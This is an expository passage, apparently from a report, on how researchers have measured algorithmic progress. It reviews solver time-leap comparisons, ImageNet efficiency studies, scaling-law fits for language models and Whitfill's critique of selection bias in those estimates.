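Old code is also at a disadvantage on a new chip. The old mixed-integer solvers use one core and can't address more than 4 gigabytes of memory, while Koch and colleagues let the new ones use up to eight cores. Some of the factor of 50 therefore comes from the new solvers' ability to use newer hardware. Running both sets of solvers on both old and new computers would show this as a larger software gain on the new computer.

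Extra computing power alone would have solved few of the remaining problems. Raising the old solvers' time limit from 2 hours to 24 let them solve only 14 more. Koch and colleagues also note that advances in hardware and algorithms have started to work against each other. New chips offer more cores, which help a solver explore many branches at once, but better algorithms leave fewer branches to explore.

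In 2020, as far as Koch and colleagues knew, no leading solver used graphics processors. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that linear programming software now uses them increasingly well. It puts the combined speed-up from hardware and algorithms for mixed-integer programs since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. The thousand-fold total from Koch and colleagues is at the bottom of that range. Graphics processors will make future crossed comparisons harder, because a solver from 2000 can't use them.

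The field has also gained competitors. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists Chinese solvers released since 2019 by Cardinal Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and others, some of which have ranked near the top of Mittelmann's public benchmarks. Newcomers were apparently able to reproduce decades of improvements within a few years.

### New logic solvers on a 1999 computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) filled in all four cells in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. SAT solvers handle the general form of the 3-SAT problem, in which a condition can involve any number of variables. When a series of guesses about which variables are true leads to a contradiction, a modern solver works out which guesses caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination.

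The challenge compared two teams. Team SW was three solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. Team HW was three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 server. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. Fichte and colleagues also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new server. The table gives the average number of problems solved per solver and, in brackets, the number solved by at least one of the three.

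| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 (87) | 80 (124) |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 (124) | 191 (198) |

On average, Team SW beat Team HW 94 to 80. When each team could use its best solver for each problem, they tied at 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, which is fair given how close the result was.

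Moving the old solvers to the new computer adds 27 solved problems, and running new solvers on the old computer adds 41, but changing both adds 138. About half of the improvement therefore appears only when both change. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most problems of any solver on the new computer (195) but the fewest of any Team SW solver on the old one (77). Fichte and colleagues suspect this is partly because it is strongly tuned to modern hardware. The oldest solver, Grasp, barely benefited from twenty years of better hardware, going from 73 problems to 76.

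These figures count results within a fixed time, so they can't be converted into an efficiency gain without the full running times. They also depend on the test set. Fichte and colleagues rejected one collection because modern solvers found it too easy, and newer competition problems because many would not fit on the old computer. They chose problems from competitions around 2009 and 2012, near the middle of the period. They also left out several early solvers, the best of which solved fewer than 20 problems even on modern hardware. Including these solvers would have given Team SW a clear win.

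### Six domains

In a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace looked for the same split in SAT solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She found that in many of these areas, gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. She described the survey as a collection of first glances, and the quality of the evidence varies a lot.

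Chess has one of the longer records, with the best programs gaining about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. A lead of 100 points means winning roughly 65 per cent of the time. Very noisy estimates are consistent with hardware providing half of the yearly gain. According to older estimates, a program must run six times faster to look one level deeper, and each level adds about 200 points for programs rated below 2,000. Together, these imply that gaining 25 points a year from software is equivalent to running about 25 per cent faster each year. For stronger programs, the same 25 points is equivalent to a larger increase in speed, because extra speed brings them fewer points. Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades, again with hardware providing around half.

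For factoring, the split between software and hardware gains is close to guesswork. The largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or 5.5 digits a year. But the computing time for each record had risen about 10,000-fold since 1990, and Grace found no good way to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing time. The physics data look clearer, with software gains matching hardware gains, but they come from a report that seems designed to win support for large simulations, so its authors probably picked simulations that had improved a lot.

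Grace trusted competitions more than retrospective studies, because organisers choose the problems before anyone knows how much progress there will be. In the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, industrial and handcrafted problems took on average 19 per cent less time each year. The rate was 13 per cent in the first two years and 36 per cent in the next two, so even a planned comparison was a poor basis for a short-term forecast. Solving times improved by 24 per cent a year for problems that had originally taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9 per cent for those that had taken less than a second.

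Grace found that most progress was incremental and fairly smooth from year to year, with some exceptions. On one chess rating list, almost all the gains after 2006 came at once, when a new version of the program Rybka appeared. In an annual challenge for Go programs, the record improved by four stones in one year and, in another period, did not improve for three years.

Some of the smoothness also comes from averaging. Hernandez and Brown make this point about Bixby's data, which combine many problems of different difficulty. Progress on a single problem can be much less even. One SAT problem in Grace's survey took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, then improved only about another tenfold by 2001. The hardware used is unclear, and the researcher who collected the times wanted to illustrate fast progress, but no plausible change in computers over two years could explain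 a 16,000-fold drop.

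## Image classifiers trained to a fixed accuracy

Researchers must choose a target accuracy before they can compare the compute used to train different image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 set off a wave of interest in the field. On ImageNet, a test that involves sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct category for 79.1 per cent of the photographs.

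They trained AlexNet and 14 later networks from public code, mostly with the recommended settings, and got the figures for one more, EfficientNet, from its developers. For each network they recorded how many passes through the 1.28 million training images it took to match AlexNet. The training compute is then

$$\text{FLOP} = 3 \times \text{operations per image} \times 1.28 \text{ million} \times \text{passes}$$

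The factor of 3 arises because training runs the network on each image and then works backwards to adjust its internal numbers, and the second step takes about twice as many operations as the first. Six networks held the record for the lowest compute. The dates are from OpenAI's published summary.

| Record-holder | Date | Passes | Operations per image (billions) | Training compute ($10^{15}$ FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
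|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6 | 44 |

Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time comes from this series. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made the training run only 11 times cheaper. Hernandez and Brown also found that the compute needed to run a trained network fell at similar rates, with halving times of 13 and 15 months in two comparisons.

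Developers reached these records in different ways. GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per image as AlexNet but needed only 8 passes through the training data instead of 90, while ShuffleNet's savings came mostly from using very little compute per image. The records also came at uneven intervals, with none for 31 months after GoogLeNet and then two within three months.

### How solid is the factor of 44?

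The measured gain depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. It had reached 78.8 per cent after 62 passes through the training data, and the remaining 28 passes added 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. Calculated from the first and last records alone, the halving time would change less, from about 15 months to 17.

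The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, mattered more. With the usual schedule, many networks reached the target accuracy on the 31st pass, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden drops with a smooth decline for every network they trained except AlexNet. This often made the later networks look two to four times more efficient, although their final accuracy barely changed.

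"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" describes its estimate of a 44-fold gain as probably too low. Developers of the later networks had tuned them for final accuracy, not for reaching 79.1 per cent quickly. The copy of AlexNet also started from better initial values than the original, which made the oldest network look more efficient than it was. However, the estimate counts only the final training run, so it leaves out the compute EfficientNet's developers used to search through many possible designs with a program.

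The gain is also hard to attribute to particular ideas. The inventors of batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, reported that it cut the compute needed for a higher accuracy by a factor of 14. Hernandez and Brown credited sparser connections with at least the factor of 4.3 that came with GoogLeNet. Shrinking one oversized network to suit the target gave a factor of 2.1, and automated design search gave about 1.8. The four factors multiply to about 230, five times the total gain, so they can't all be independent.

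Using a smaller test with 60,000 tiny images, Jordan (2024) found one reason such gains don't multiply, reported in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*. Adding a better way of setting a network's initial values to a basic training method cut the number of passes through the training data from 21 to 18. Removing it from the finished method raised the number from 9.9 to 12.8. The technique saved about three passes in both cases, but because the finished method needs fewer passes, the efficiency gain was 1.29 there and 1.17 in the basic method. Jordan saw the same pattern for nearly every technique in the finished method. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains of several techniques may get the total badly wrong.

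### Translation, games and effective compute

Hernandez and Brown made four shorter comparisons outside vision:

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Efficiency gain | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61 | 3 years |
| The same, at a higher score | GNMT | Transformer | 9 | 1 year |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five | A retrained OpenAI Five | 5 | 2 months |

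The first gain is the $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP used to train Seq2Seq divided by a fifth of the Transformer's $3.3 \times 10^{18}$, because the Transformer matched Seq2Seq about 20 per cent of the way through its training. The game results are much weaker evidence of a trend. Each comes from one research group refining its own system, and the original OpenAI Five, unlike the retrained version, had to keep adapting to changes in the game.

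All four rates are faster than the one for images, and this affected how Hernandez and Brown interpreted their estimate of effective compute, apparently the first of its kind. They calculated a 7.5-million-fold rise between 2012 and 2018 by multiplying the growth in compute for the largest training runs by 25, the efficiency gain of ShuffleNet v2, the record-holder in 2018. The product is an estimate of how much more compute developers would have needed in 2018 if they had simply enlarged the networks of 2012, along with their training data, and done a little tuning.

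Using the gain of 61 from translation instead of 25 would raise the total to about 18 million. Hernandez and Brown thought the true figure was probably higher than 7.5 million because their method leaves out advances that make something possible for the first time. AlexNet was such an advance, but the series doesn't include its gain because no earlier system had reached the same accuracy. They guessed that enlarging DQN, an early game-playing network, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute.

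They also acknowledged that 25 could be too high because some improvements may work only for images. Scale is another problem, because the factor of 25 comes from training runs of less than $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, whereas GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, took about 500 times as much compute as AlexNet. Multiplying the two trends assumes that the gain is the same at both sizes, which nobody had tested.

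### The rate depends on the target

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu raised the main objection to this method in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They argued that the measured gain depends on the target accuracy. An early network can reach an easy target with a modest increase in compute, so later methods seem to save little. It may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or may never reach it, so nearly all the progress seems to come from better methods. By 2019 AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, and ResNet-50 needed nearly twice as much compute to reach it as the older GoogLeNet did, although ResNet-50's final accuracy was much higher.

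Some methods also work well only at large scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who applied modern techniques to a 1989 network that recognised handwritten digits and more than halved its error rate without extra compute or data. But a miniature version of the Vision Transformer, one of the most successful modern designs, performed poorly with the same small amount of compute. If the accuracy target were low enough, switching to that design would appear to reduce efficiency.

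Hernandez and Brown had worried about this and tried a second target, ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9 per cent. They found a tenfold gain and a halving time of 17 months, close to the 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy. However, OpenAI's public table lists the two training runs at 17 and 0.75 units of compute, a ratio of about 23. If those entries are right, the halving time at the higher target was closer to a year and doesn't match the one for AlexNet's accuracy.

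Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the halving time at five accuracy targets. They used a stricter score that counts only the network's top prediction, on which AlexNet gets about 63 per cent.

| Target accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The halving times differ by more than tenfold, but almost all of that spread comes from the last row. A halving time of 0.67 months would mean a gain of roughly 250,000-fold a year, which is absurd as a lasting rate. Top networks trained without extra images had only reached about 87 per cent, so this estimate probably depends on a few networks released close together. As the target rises from 60 to 84 per cent, the halving time falls by about 30 per cent. The choice of target therefore matters, but much less when the target is well below the best accuracy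 of the day.

### A scaling law fitted to 124 networks

To avoid choosing a target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to the published results of 124 image classifiers. When accuracy is high, the formula is approximately

$$\text{error} \approx A\,e^{-a t}\,C^{-\alpha} + B\,e^{-b t}\,D^{-\beta}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $D$ is the number of training images and $t$ is years since 2012. The first term is the error due to limited compute and the second is due to limited data. Both shrink as methods improve, at rates $a$ and $b$. Comparing networks from the same year with different budgets reveals how much compute helps, and comparing networks from different years with similar budgets reveals how much newer methods help.

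The halving time follows from the first term. Halving the compute multiplies this term by $2^{\alpha}$, while waiting $t$ years multiplies it by $e^{-at}$. These effects cancel when $t = \alpha \ln 2 / a$. With the fitted values $\alpha = 0.154$ and $a = 0.159$, the halving time is 0.67 years, or 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of the data and got an average of 8.95 months, usually rounded to 9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

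This very wide interval allows anything from about 1.4-fold to 8-fold progress a year. It includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the two studies don't really disagree. Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons for their faster central estimate. One is that AlexNet's accuracy was a low target, but their own table gives less than 8 months at an even lower one, so this can't explain much of the difference. The other is that the retrained networks all benefited from modern software, which hides some of the progress since 2012. But faster software doesn't change the number of operations in a training run, so it could matter only where Erdil and Besiroglu inferred that number from how long the chips ran.

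The choice of networks may matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu used the original published results, leaving out retrained copies and any network developed with automated design search. This excludes EfficientNet, the last record-holder in Hernandez and Brown's study. Few papers reported their training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate it from the network's design or from chip time. Their figure for AlexNet is $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, while Hernandez and Brown's is $2.7 \times 10^{17}$.

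Quite different sets of parameters fit the data almost equally well, and Erdil and Besiroglu had to add assumptions about plausible values to keep the data terms realistic. Their formula also assumes a constant rate of progress, because they had too few networks to estimate a separate rate for each year. The 9-month figure is therefore not evidence that progress was constant, and they warn against concluding that it was.

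Estimates made by fitting a curve still depend on the accuracy target. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes curve fitting as effectively averaging over different targets. If the halving time is shorter at higher accuracies, the average depends on which networks are in the dataset.

### Saving compute and saving data

Analysts can also use the formula to divide one network's improvement over another into parts due to better methods, more compute and more data. The split depends on which change they make first, as it did in the crossed tests of old and new solvers, so Erdil and Besiroglu averaged the results over every possible order, using a technique from game theory called the Shapley value.

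Better methods accounted for 65 per cent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but 42 per cent of that from AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger and later network. Across all the pairs of networks compared, the share ranged from 25 to 71 per cent. Epoch AI's summary is that roughly 45 per cent of the improvement came from compute, 45 per cent from methods and 10 per cent from data.

Better methods can reach the same accuracy with fewer operations, which saves compute, or with fewer images, which saves data. Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement to compute-saving progress as to data-saving progress. This finding is uncertain, because they estimated that better methods increased the effective amount of training data by 38 per cent a year, with an interval from −47 to 134 per cent. The results are therefore consistent with substantial data-saving progress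 or none at all.

### No newer count for ImageNet

OpenAI planned to continue the series and invited researchers to submit more efficient networks. As of January 2025, its submissions page, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), had not changed since 1 June 2020, and the latest image entry was EfficientNet.

Nobody seems to have updated the statistical estimate either. *GATE* still used Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for vision in 2025. Researchers have mostly moved on to text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same statistical approach to it, and the estimates collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026 are all for language models.

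The closest thing to a continuation is the contest to train a network to 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the small image test that Jordan used. Jordan's 2024 method needed $3.6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP. The best method of 2011 used 26 times as much and reached only 80.5 per cent, so the efficiency gain at 94 per cent must be more than 26-fold. The exact gain is unknown because the old method might never have reached 94 per cent. Training times have since fallen from 2.59 seconds to 1.98 and then to 1.83 in 2026, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. But training time on a chip doesn't measure the number of operations used, and CIFAR-10 is a far easier test than ImageNet.

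Hernandez and Brown declined to predict whether their trend would continue, but they suggested that gains of only about 2-fold every five years would count as a slowdown. More than seven years after EfficientNet, no newer ImageNet series exists to compare with that rate.

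## Language models from 2012 to 2023: a statistical estimate

In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and seven co-authors, mostly from Epoch AI and MIT, adapted the curve-fitting method used for image classifiers to language models. Their paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is the source of the widely quoted halving time of about eight months.

The team collected about 410 models, mostly from published papers, and tested 25 of them itself. It could use only the 231 with a known test score, publication date, size and amount of training data. It then removed about 50 of these by keeping at most three models per paper, so that a few papers would not dominate. It left out models that learned from a larger model, looked up text while running or came from an automated design search, because these probably scale differently.

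All the scores come from three old tests of text prediction: Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. The two WikiText tests use the same Wikipedia articles for testing but supply different amounts of training text. Papers usually report perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as an even choice among 20 words, and it corresponds to a loss of about 3.

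### What the formula contains

The team fitted this formula to the data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}}\,e^{-a_y(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\,e^{-b_y(Y-Y_0)}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers), $D$ is the number of words or word fragments in the training data, and $Y$ is the publication date in years, counted from a reference date $Y_0$. The other letters are constants estimated in the fit.

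$E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the error from the model being too small. It shrinks as $N$ grows, at a rate set by $a$, and for a model of unchanged size it is multiplied by $e^{-a_y}$ each year. The third term describes the error from limited data in the same way. Without the two exponentials, the formula is the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it.

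The constant $b_y$ is the yearly fall in the data term, but an efficiency gain is a saving in data, so the team had to convert one into the other. Suppose better methods make each word of training data worth $e^{r}$ times as much every year. Then $D$ words in year $Y$ do the work of $D\,e^{r(Y-Y_0)}$ words in the reference year. Putting this effective amount into the original scaling law gives

$$\frac{B}{\left(D\,e^{r(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{b}} = \frac{B}{D^{b}}\,e^{-br(Y-Y_0)}$$

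Comparing this with the third term gives $b_y = br$, so the yearly rate is $r = b_y/b$. By the same argument, the rate for model size is $a_y/a$. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so the rate for compute is the sum of these two rates.

In the preprint, $b$ was 0.040 and $b_y$ was 0.036, which gives a rate of 0.9 for data, or about 2.5-fold a year. For model size, $a$ was 0.068 and $a_y$ was 0.004, which gives only 6 per cent a year. Together, the two rates imply that the compute needed falls 2.6-fold a year, halving every 8.7 months. The team reported 8.4 months, the median from refitting the formula to 100 random resamples of the data.

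A simpler formula would use total compute instead of $N$ and $D$. The team tried this and got halving times of 1 to 5 months, which it rejected as implausible. That formula would predict the same loss for a model with one parameter trained on $10^{24}$ words as for one with $10^{12}$ parameters trained on $10^{12}$ words.

### Choosing between versions of the formula

The formula has many possible versions. For example, the three tests could have different constants or different rates of progress, or progress could affect only the use of data. The team compared 15 versions, each with six strengths of a penalty that pulls the constants towards zero, for a total of 90 combinations.

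The team chose between the formulas by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each formula, it removed one language model from the data, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss and recorded the squared error. It repeated this for every model and averaged the errors. A formula with too many constants can fit the noise in the data used to fit it, but it then tends to predict the missing models' losses badly.

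The team's preferred version has separate values of $A$ and $B$ for each test and shares the other parameters across tests. It sets $E$ to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it. One version with a separate rate of progress for each test did slightly better, but the team preferred the simpler one because it gives a single rate.

Cross-validation gives good evidence that there was progress, but it is much less useful for choosing between kinds of progress. In the preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, versions of the formula with no improvement over time had average squared errors of at least 0.063, compared with 0.049 for the preferred version. The team also considered whether better methods change the exponents $a$ and $b$, which would make their gains depend on scale. A version in which this was the only kind of progress predicted about as badly as the versions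 with none, and the team concluded that the effect was negligible. In the conference version of the paper, however, a formula that gives Transformers their own exponents has a lowest error of 0.044, compared with 0.047 for the preferred formula. This small difference favours the scale-dependent formula, although the paper's text still describes the preferred one as the better predictor.

### Eight months and a factor of 22,000

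According to the paper, better methods improved performance from 2014 to 2023 as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have. The data go back to 2012, but this period starts in 2014 because the earliest model with known training compute dates from that year.

Over nine years, a halving time of 7.5 months gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. A halving time of 8.4 months gives 7,400-fold, and the 6.1 months that the preferred formula produced in the conference version gives more than 200,000-fold. The team also warned that it had not seen a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in its data, because early researchers didn't train models with enough compute for such a gain to be visible. Gundlach and colleagues later ran experiments to try to explain the factor of 22,000.

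A more direct check gives a slower rate of progress. The team took models that performed about as well as Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, and fitted a line to their training compute over time. The halving time was 11.7 months in the conference version, and 16.6 months when the reference model was ALiBi instead. This check is not very reliable either, because the lines rest on only a few models and the preprint gave 14.9 months for Megatron-LM.

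The estimate covers software progress, including better training data, because the formula can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. It leaves out improvements made after the main phase of training.

### Scaling contributed more than methods

Training compute grew around a million-fold over the same nine years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, slightly under two-thirds of that growth came from more compute.

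The team also split the improvement between pairs of models, using the Shapley averaging that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for images. These are some of the results from the conference version, in per cent:

| From | To | Larger model | More data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 17 | 40 | 44 |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 50 | 26 | 24 |
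| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 83 | 0 | 18 |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 57 | 38 | 5 |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 62 | 25 | 13 |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises the split as 60 to 95 per cent from scaling and 5 to 40 per cent from methods. The share due to methods is generally smaller for the later pairs. The team attributes this to rapid growth in spending on compute from around 2018, while methods kept improving at a similar speed.

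To test whether the rate of progress had changed, the team estimated separate rates before and after a chosen year. Progress was much faster after the break when the team placed the break at the start of 2017, but usually only slightly faster when they placed it in any other year from 2016 to 2020. The team found no strong evidence of a big acceleration, but had too few models to rule out a smaller change.

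The Transformer is the clearest candidate for a jump in efficiency. By adding a term for it, the team estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 in the preprint and 9.6 in the conference version, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.3 to 34.5 for the latter. Either gain equals about two years of average progress. The team lowered its estimate for the Chinchilla law, which developers use to balance model size against data. The preprint put the gain at 1.75 to 4, depending on scale, and the conference version put it at 1.25 to 1.6. At a halving time of eight months, the revised gain equals about three to five months of progress.

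### How the interval moved

| Version | Formulas included | Median halving time (months) | Interval (months) | Same interval as a factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred one | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 1.8–6.4 |
| Preprint | Ten best fits | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 (95%) | 1.6–256 |
| Conference | Preferred one | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 2.1–12 |
| Conference | Many versions | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 (90%) | 1.4–133 |

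The preprint abstract of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives an interval of 5 to 14 months, while the conference abstract gives 2 to 22. Most of the difference comes from which kind of interval the team chose to put in the abstract, rather than from the estimate becoming less certain. The narrower interval assumes that the preferred formula is right, while the wider one also allows for uncertainty about which formula is right. The preprint's main text already included an interval of the wider kind, 1.5 to 17.6 months.

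The team had also rechecked its data, corrected errors, and changed how it pooled the formulas. The preprint pooled the ten best combinations of formula and penalty, which could include the same formula several times. The conference version used one penalty strength for each formula, which gave more weight to formulas whose results differed.

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho lists the result as a factor of 3 per year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64. These limits are the conference abstract's 22 and 2 months, converted into factors per year. Ho labels this a 95 per cent interval, but it is labelled a 90 per cent interval in the conference abstract. Ho also mentions a bug that Parker Whitfill, whose critique is discussed below, found in the code, but says it didn't change the numbers much.

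A factor of 64 a year is hard to believe, and the team said it was sceptical of the fastest rates in its intervals. Even without those rates, the result is consistent with progress anywhere from slightly faster than Moore's law to several times faster.

### Compute and the calendar rise together

The estimate is uncertain mainly because newer models usually have both better methods and more compute. If the two always rose together, no formula could separate their effects.

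Suppose, for example, that every developer used ten times as much data each year, and that the data term fell by about 12 per cent a year. These invented combinations would all fit perfectly:

| Exponent $b$ | Yearly fall $b_y$ | Implied gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 1.35-fold a year |
| 0.04 | 0.038 | 2.6-fold a year |
| 0.03 | 0.061 | 7.6-fold a year |

More data accounts for most of the improvement in the first row, while better methods account for nearly half of it in the last. A small change in $b$ has a large effect on the result because it changes how much of the improvement is left to attribute to $b_y$, and because the rate is $b_y$ divided by a very small number.

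The fit to the real data gives an answer only because developers published models of different sizes in the same year. But the answer is sensitive to changes in the data. Between the preprint and the conference version, corrections to the data reduced $b$ from 0.040 to 0.030 while $b_y$ hardly changed, and the rate for data rose from 0.9 to nearly 1.3.

The estimate also depends on how training data is defined. The team counted the size of the dataset, but many models pass through their data several times. When the team counted every pass, and assumed one pass for papers that didn't report a number, the median halving time was 9.1 months in the preprint. The same calculation with the corrected data gave 1.7 months, with an interval that included negative values. The team had good reasons to distrust this definition, since some papers reported 100 to 1,000 passes and a model learns less from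 text each time it is repeated. Still, a result that changes this much when the data is corrected is not robust.

The split between model size and data is even less stable. In about 5 per cent of resamples, the sum of $a_y$ and $b_y$ was negative, and when one was high the other was usually low. Ho writes in the 2026 review that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the estimated gains from data efficiency to model-size efficiency, although the combined rate for compute was much more stable.

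Changes in how researchers tested their models may also look like progress. The team estimates that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent. Switching from whole words to word fragments lowered it by about 30 per cent in one LSTM. In a copy of GPT-3, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, a drop equal to nearly four years of average progress. The team expects most such differences to act as noise, and a formula that allowed for vocabulary size gave a similar halving time. Longer context, meaning more preceding text for the model to use, is harder to treat as noise. The team's rough calculation is that its yearly effect on loss was 10 to 60 per cent as large as that of better methods.

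### Whitfill's objection

More data of the same kind would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't solve the problem described in Whitfill (2025), *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula makes the quality of methods depend only on the date. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic, xAI and a university department had equally good methods in 2025. Whitfill replaces this assumption with an average trend plus a deviation $\varepsilon$, positive for a laboratory ahead of the trend and negative for one behind it. The team's data don't include $\varepsilon$.

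This would be harmless if $\varepsilon$ were unrelated to how much compute a laboratory used. But Whitfill argues that laboratories choose their compute after seeing how good their methods are, for instance in small experiments. If so, $\varepsilon$ and compute are likely to be correlated, although the direction isn't obvious. Laboratories with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a laboratory with much better methods may have little reason to build a large dataset if it can release the leading model without one.

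The regression then credits the wrong cause. Whitfill shows this for the data term alone, by assuming an extremely large model and no floor. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln L = \ln B - b\ln D - b_y(Y-Y_0) - b\,\varepsilon$$

The team's regression has no $\varepsilon$, so if laboratories with better methods use more data, the fitted $b$ includes some of the effect of those methods and is too high. Data also grow over time, so too much of the yearly improvement is attributed to data growth, and the fitted $b_y$ is too low. Both errors make $b_y/b$ too small.

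Whitfill proves that the bias has the opposite sign to the correlation. The regression understates progress if better methods tend to be used with more data, and overstates it if they tend to be used with less. The theorem assumes that datasets have grown, that more data help, that methods have improved and that any negative relationship isn't too strong.

The size of the bias follows from the proof. Let $r$ be the true yearly rate and $g$ the yearly growth in $\ln D$. Let $k$ be the covariance between $\ln D$ and $\varepsilon$, divided by the part of the variance in $\ln D$ that the calendar doesn't explain. With enough data, the regression gives

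$$\text{measured rate} = \frac{r - gk}{1+k}$$

The variance under $k$ is small when data and dates rise closely together, so this collinearity magnifies the selection bias as well as making the estimate noisy.

Whitfill tested this in a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates but invented losses. The true rate of progress in the simulation was set at 45 per cent a year, about half of what the team had found. The regression gave 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and $\varepsilon$ was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on an assumption about how much laboratories differ.

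### A ninefold overstatement?

Whitfill compared exponents to see which way the real bias might go. Selection can't affect the results of experiments that keep the methods fixed and change only the model's size and data. Two analyses of such experiments put $b$ at about 0.37, whereas the team's preprint has 0.04. If 0.37 is right and $b_y$ stays the same, the rate is about nine times too high.

This ninefold reduction applies to the growth rate, not to the factor per year. The preprint's rate for data would fall from 0.9 to about 0.1, so data efficiency would improve by about 10 per cent a year instead of multiplying by 2.5. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

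The team had already noticed the gap and had a different explanation. About 80 per cent of its models with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP. Over most of that range, a curve with the Chinchilla exponents has a similar slope to one with much smaller exponents, so the two are hard to distinguish using this data. The team's fit also implies that loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.05, almost exactly the value Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020.

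The missing floor may be another cause. A formula without a floor has to fit the whole loss, which falls by a smaller percentage than its reducible part, so the fitted exponents are smaller. The team gave this explanation little weight because adding a floor left the exponents almost unchanged. But that fit put the floor for WikiText-103 at zero, which can't be right for real text, so the test was weak. If the missing floor is responsible, it should have reduced $b$ and $b_y$ by similar proportions and left the rate roughly unchanged.

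Whitfill's formula suggests that selection can't explain the whole gap. The fitted exponent is $b(1+k)$, so turning 0.37 into 0.04 requires $k$ to be about −0.89. With a measured rate of 0.9, the true rate would then be roughly $0.10 - 0.89g$, which is negative if datasets grew by more than about 11 per cent a year. The simulation's results imply growth of around 2.6-fold a year. If selection were the only cause, methods would have become much worse while language models were improving rapidly. The ninefold figure is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias, but the objection still holds. Nobody knows whether the true rate is higher or lower than the estimate.

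Ho accepted the criticism in the 2026 review, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thought that efficiency was improving severalfold each year, partly because other methods gave similar results. Whitfill points out that the problem affects almost every estimate based on models that developers chose to build, so agreement between such estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

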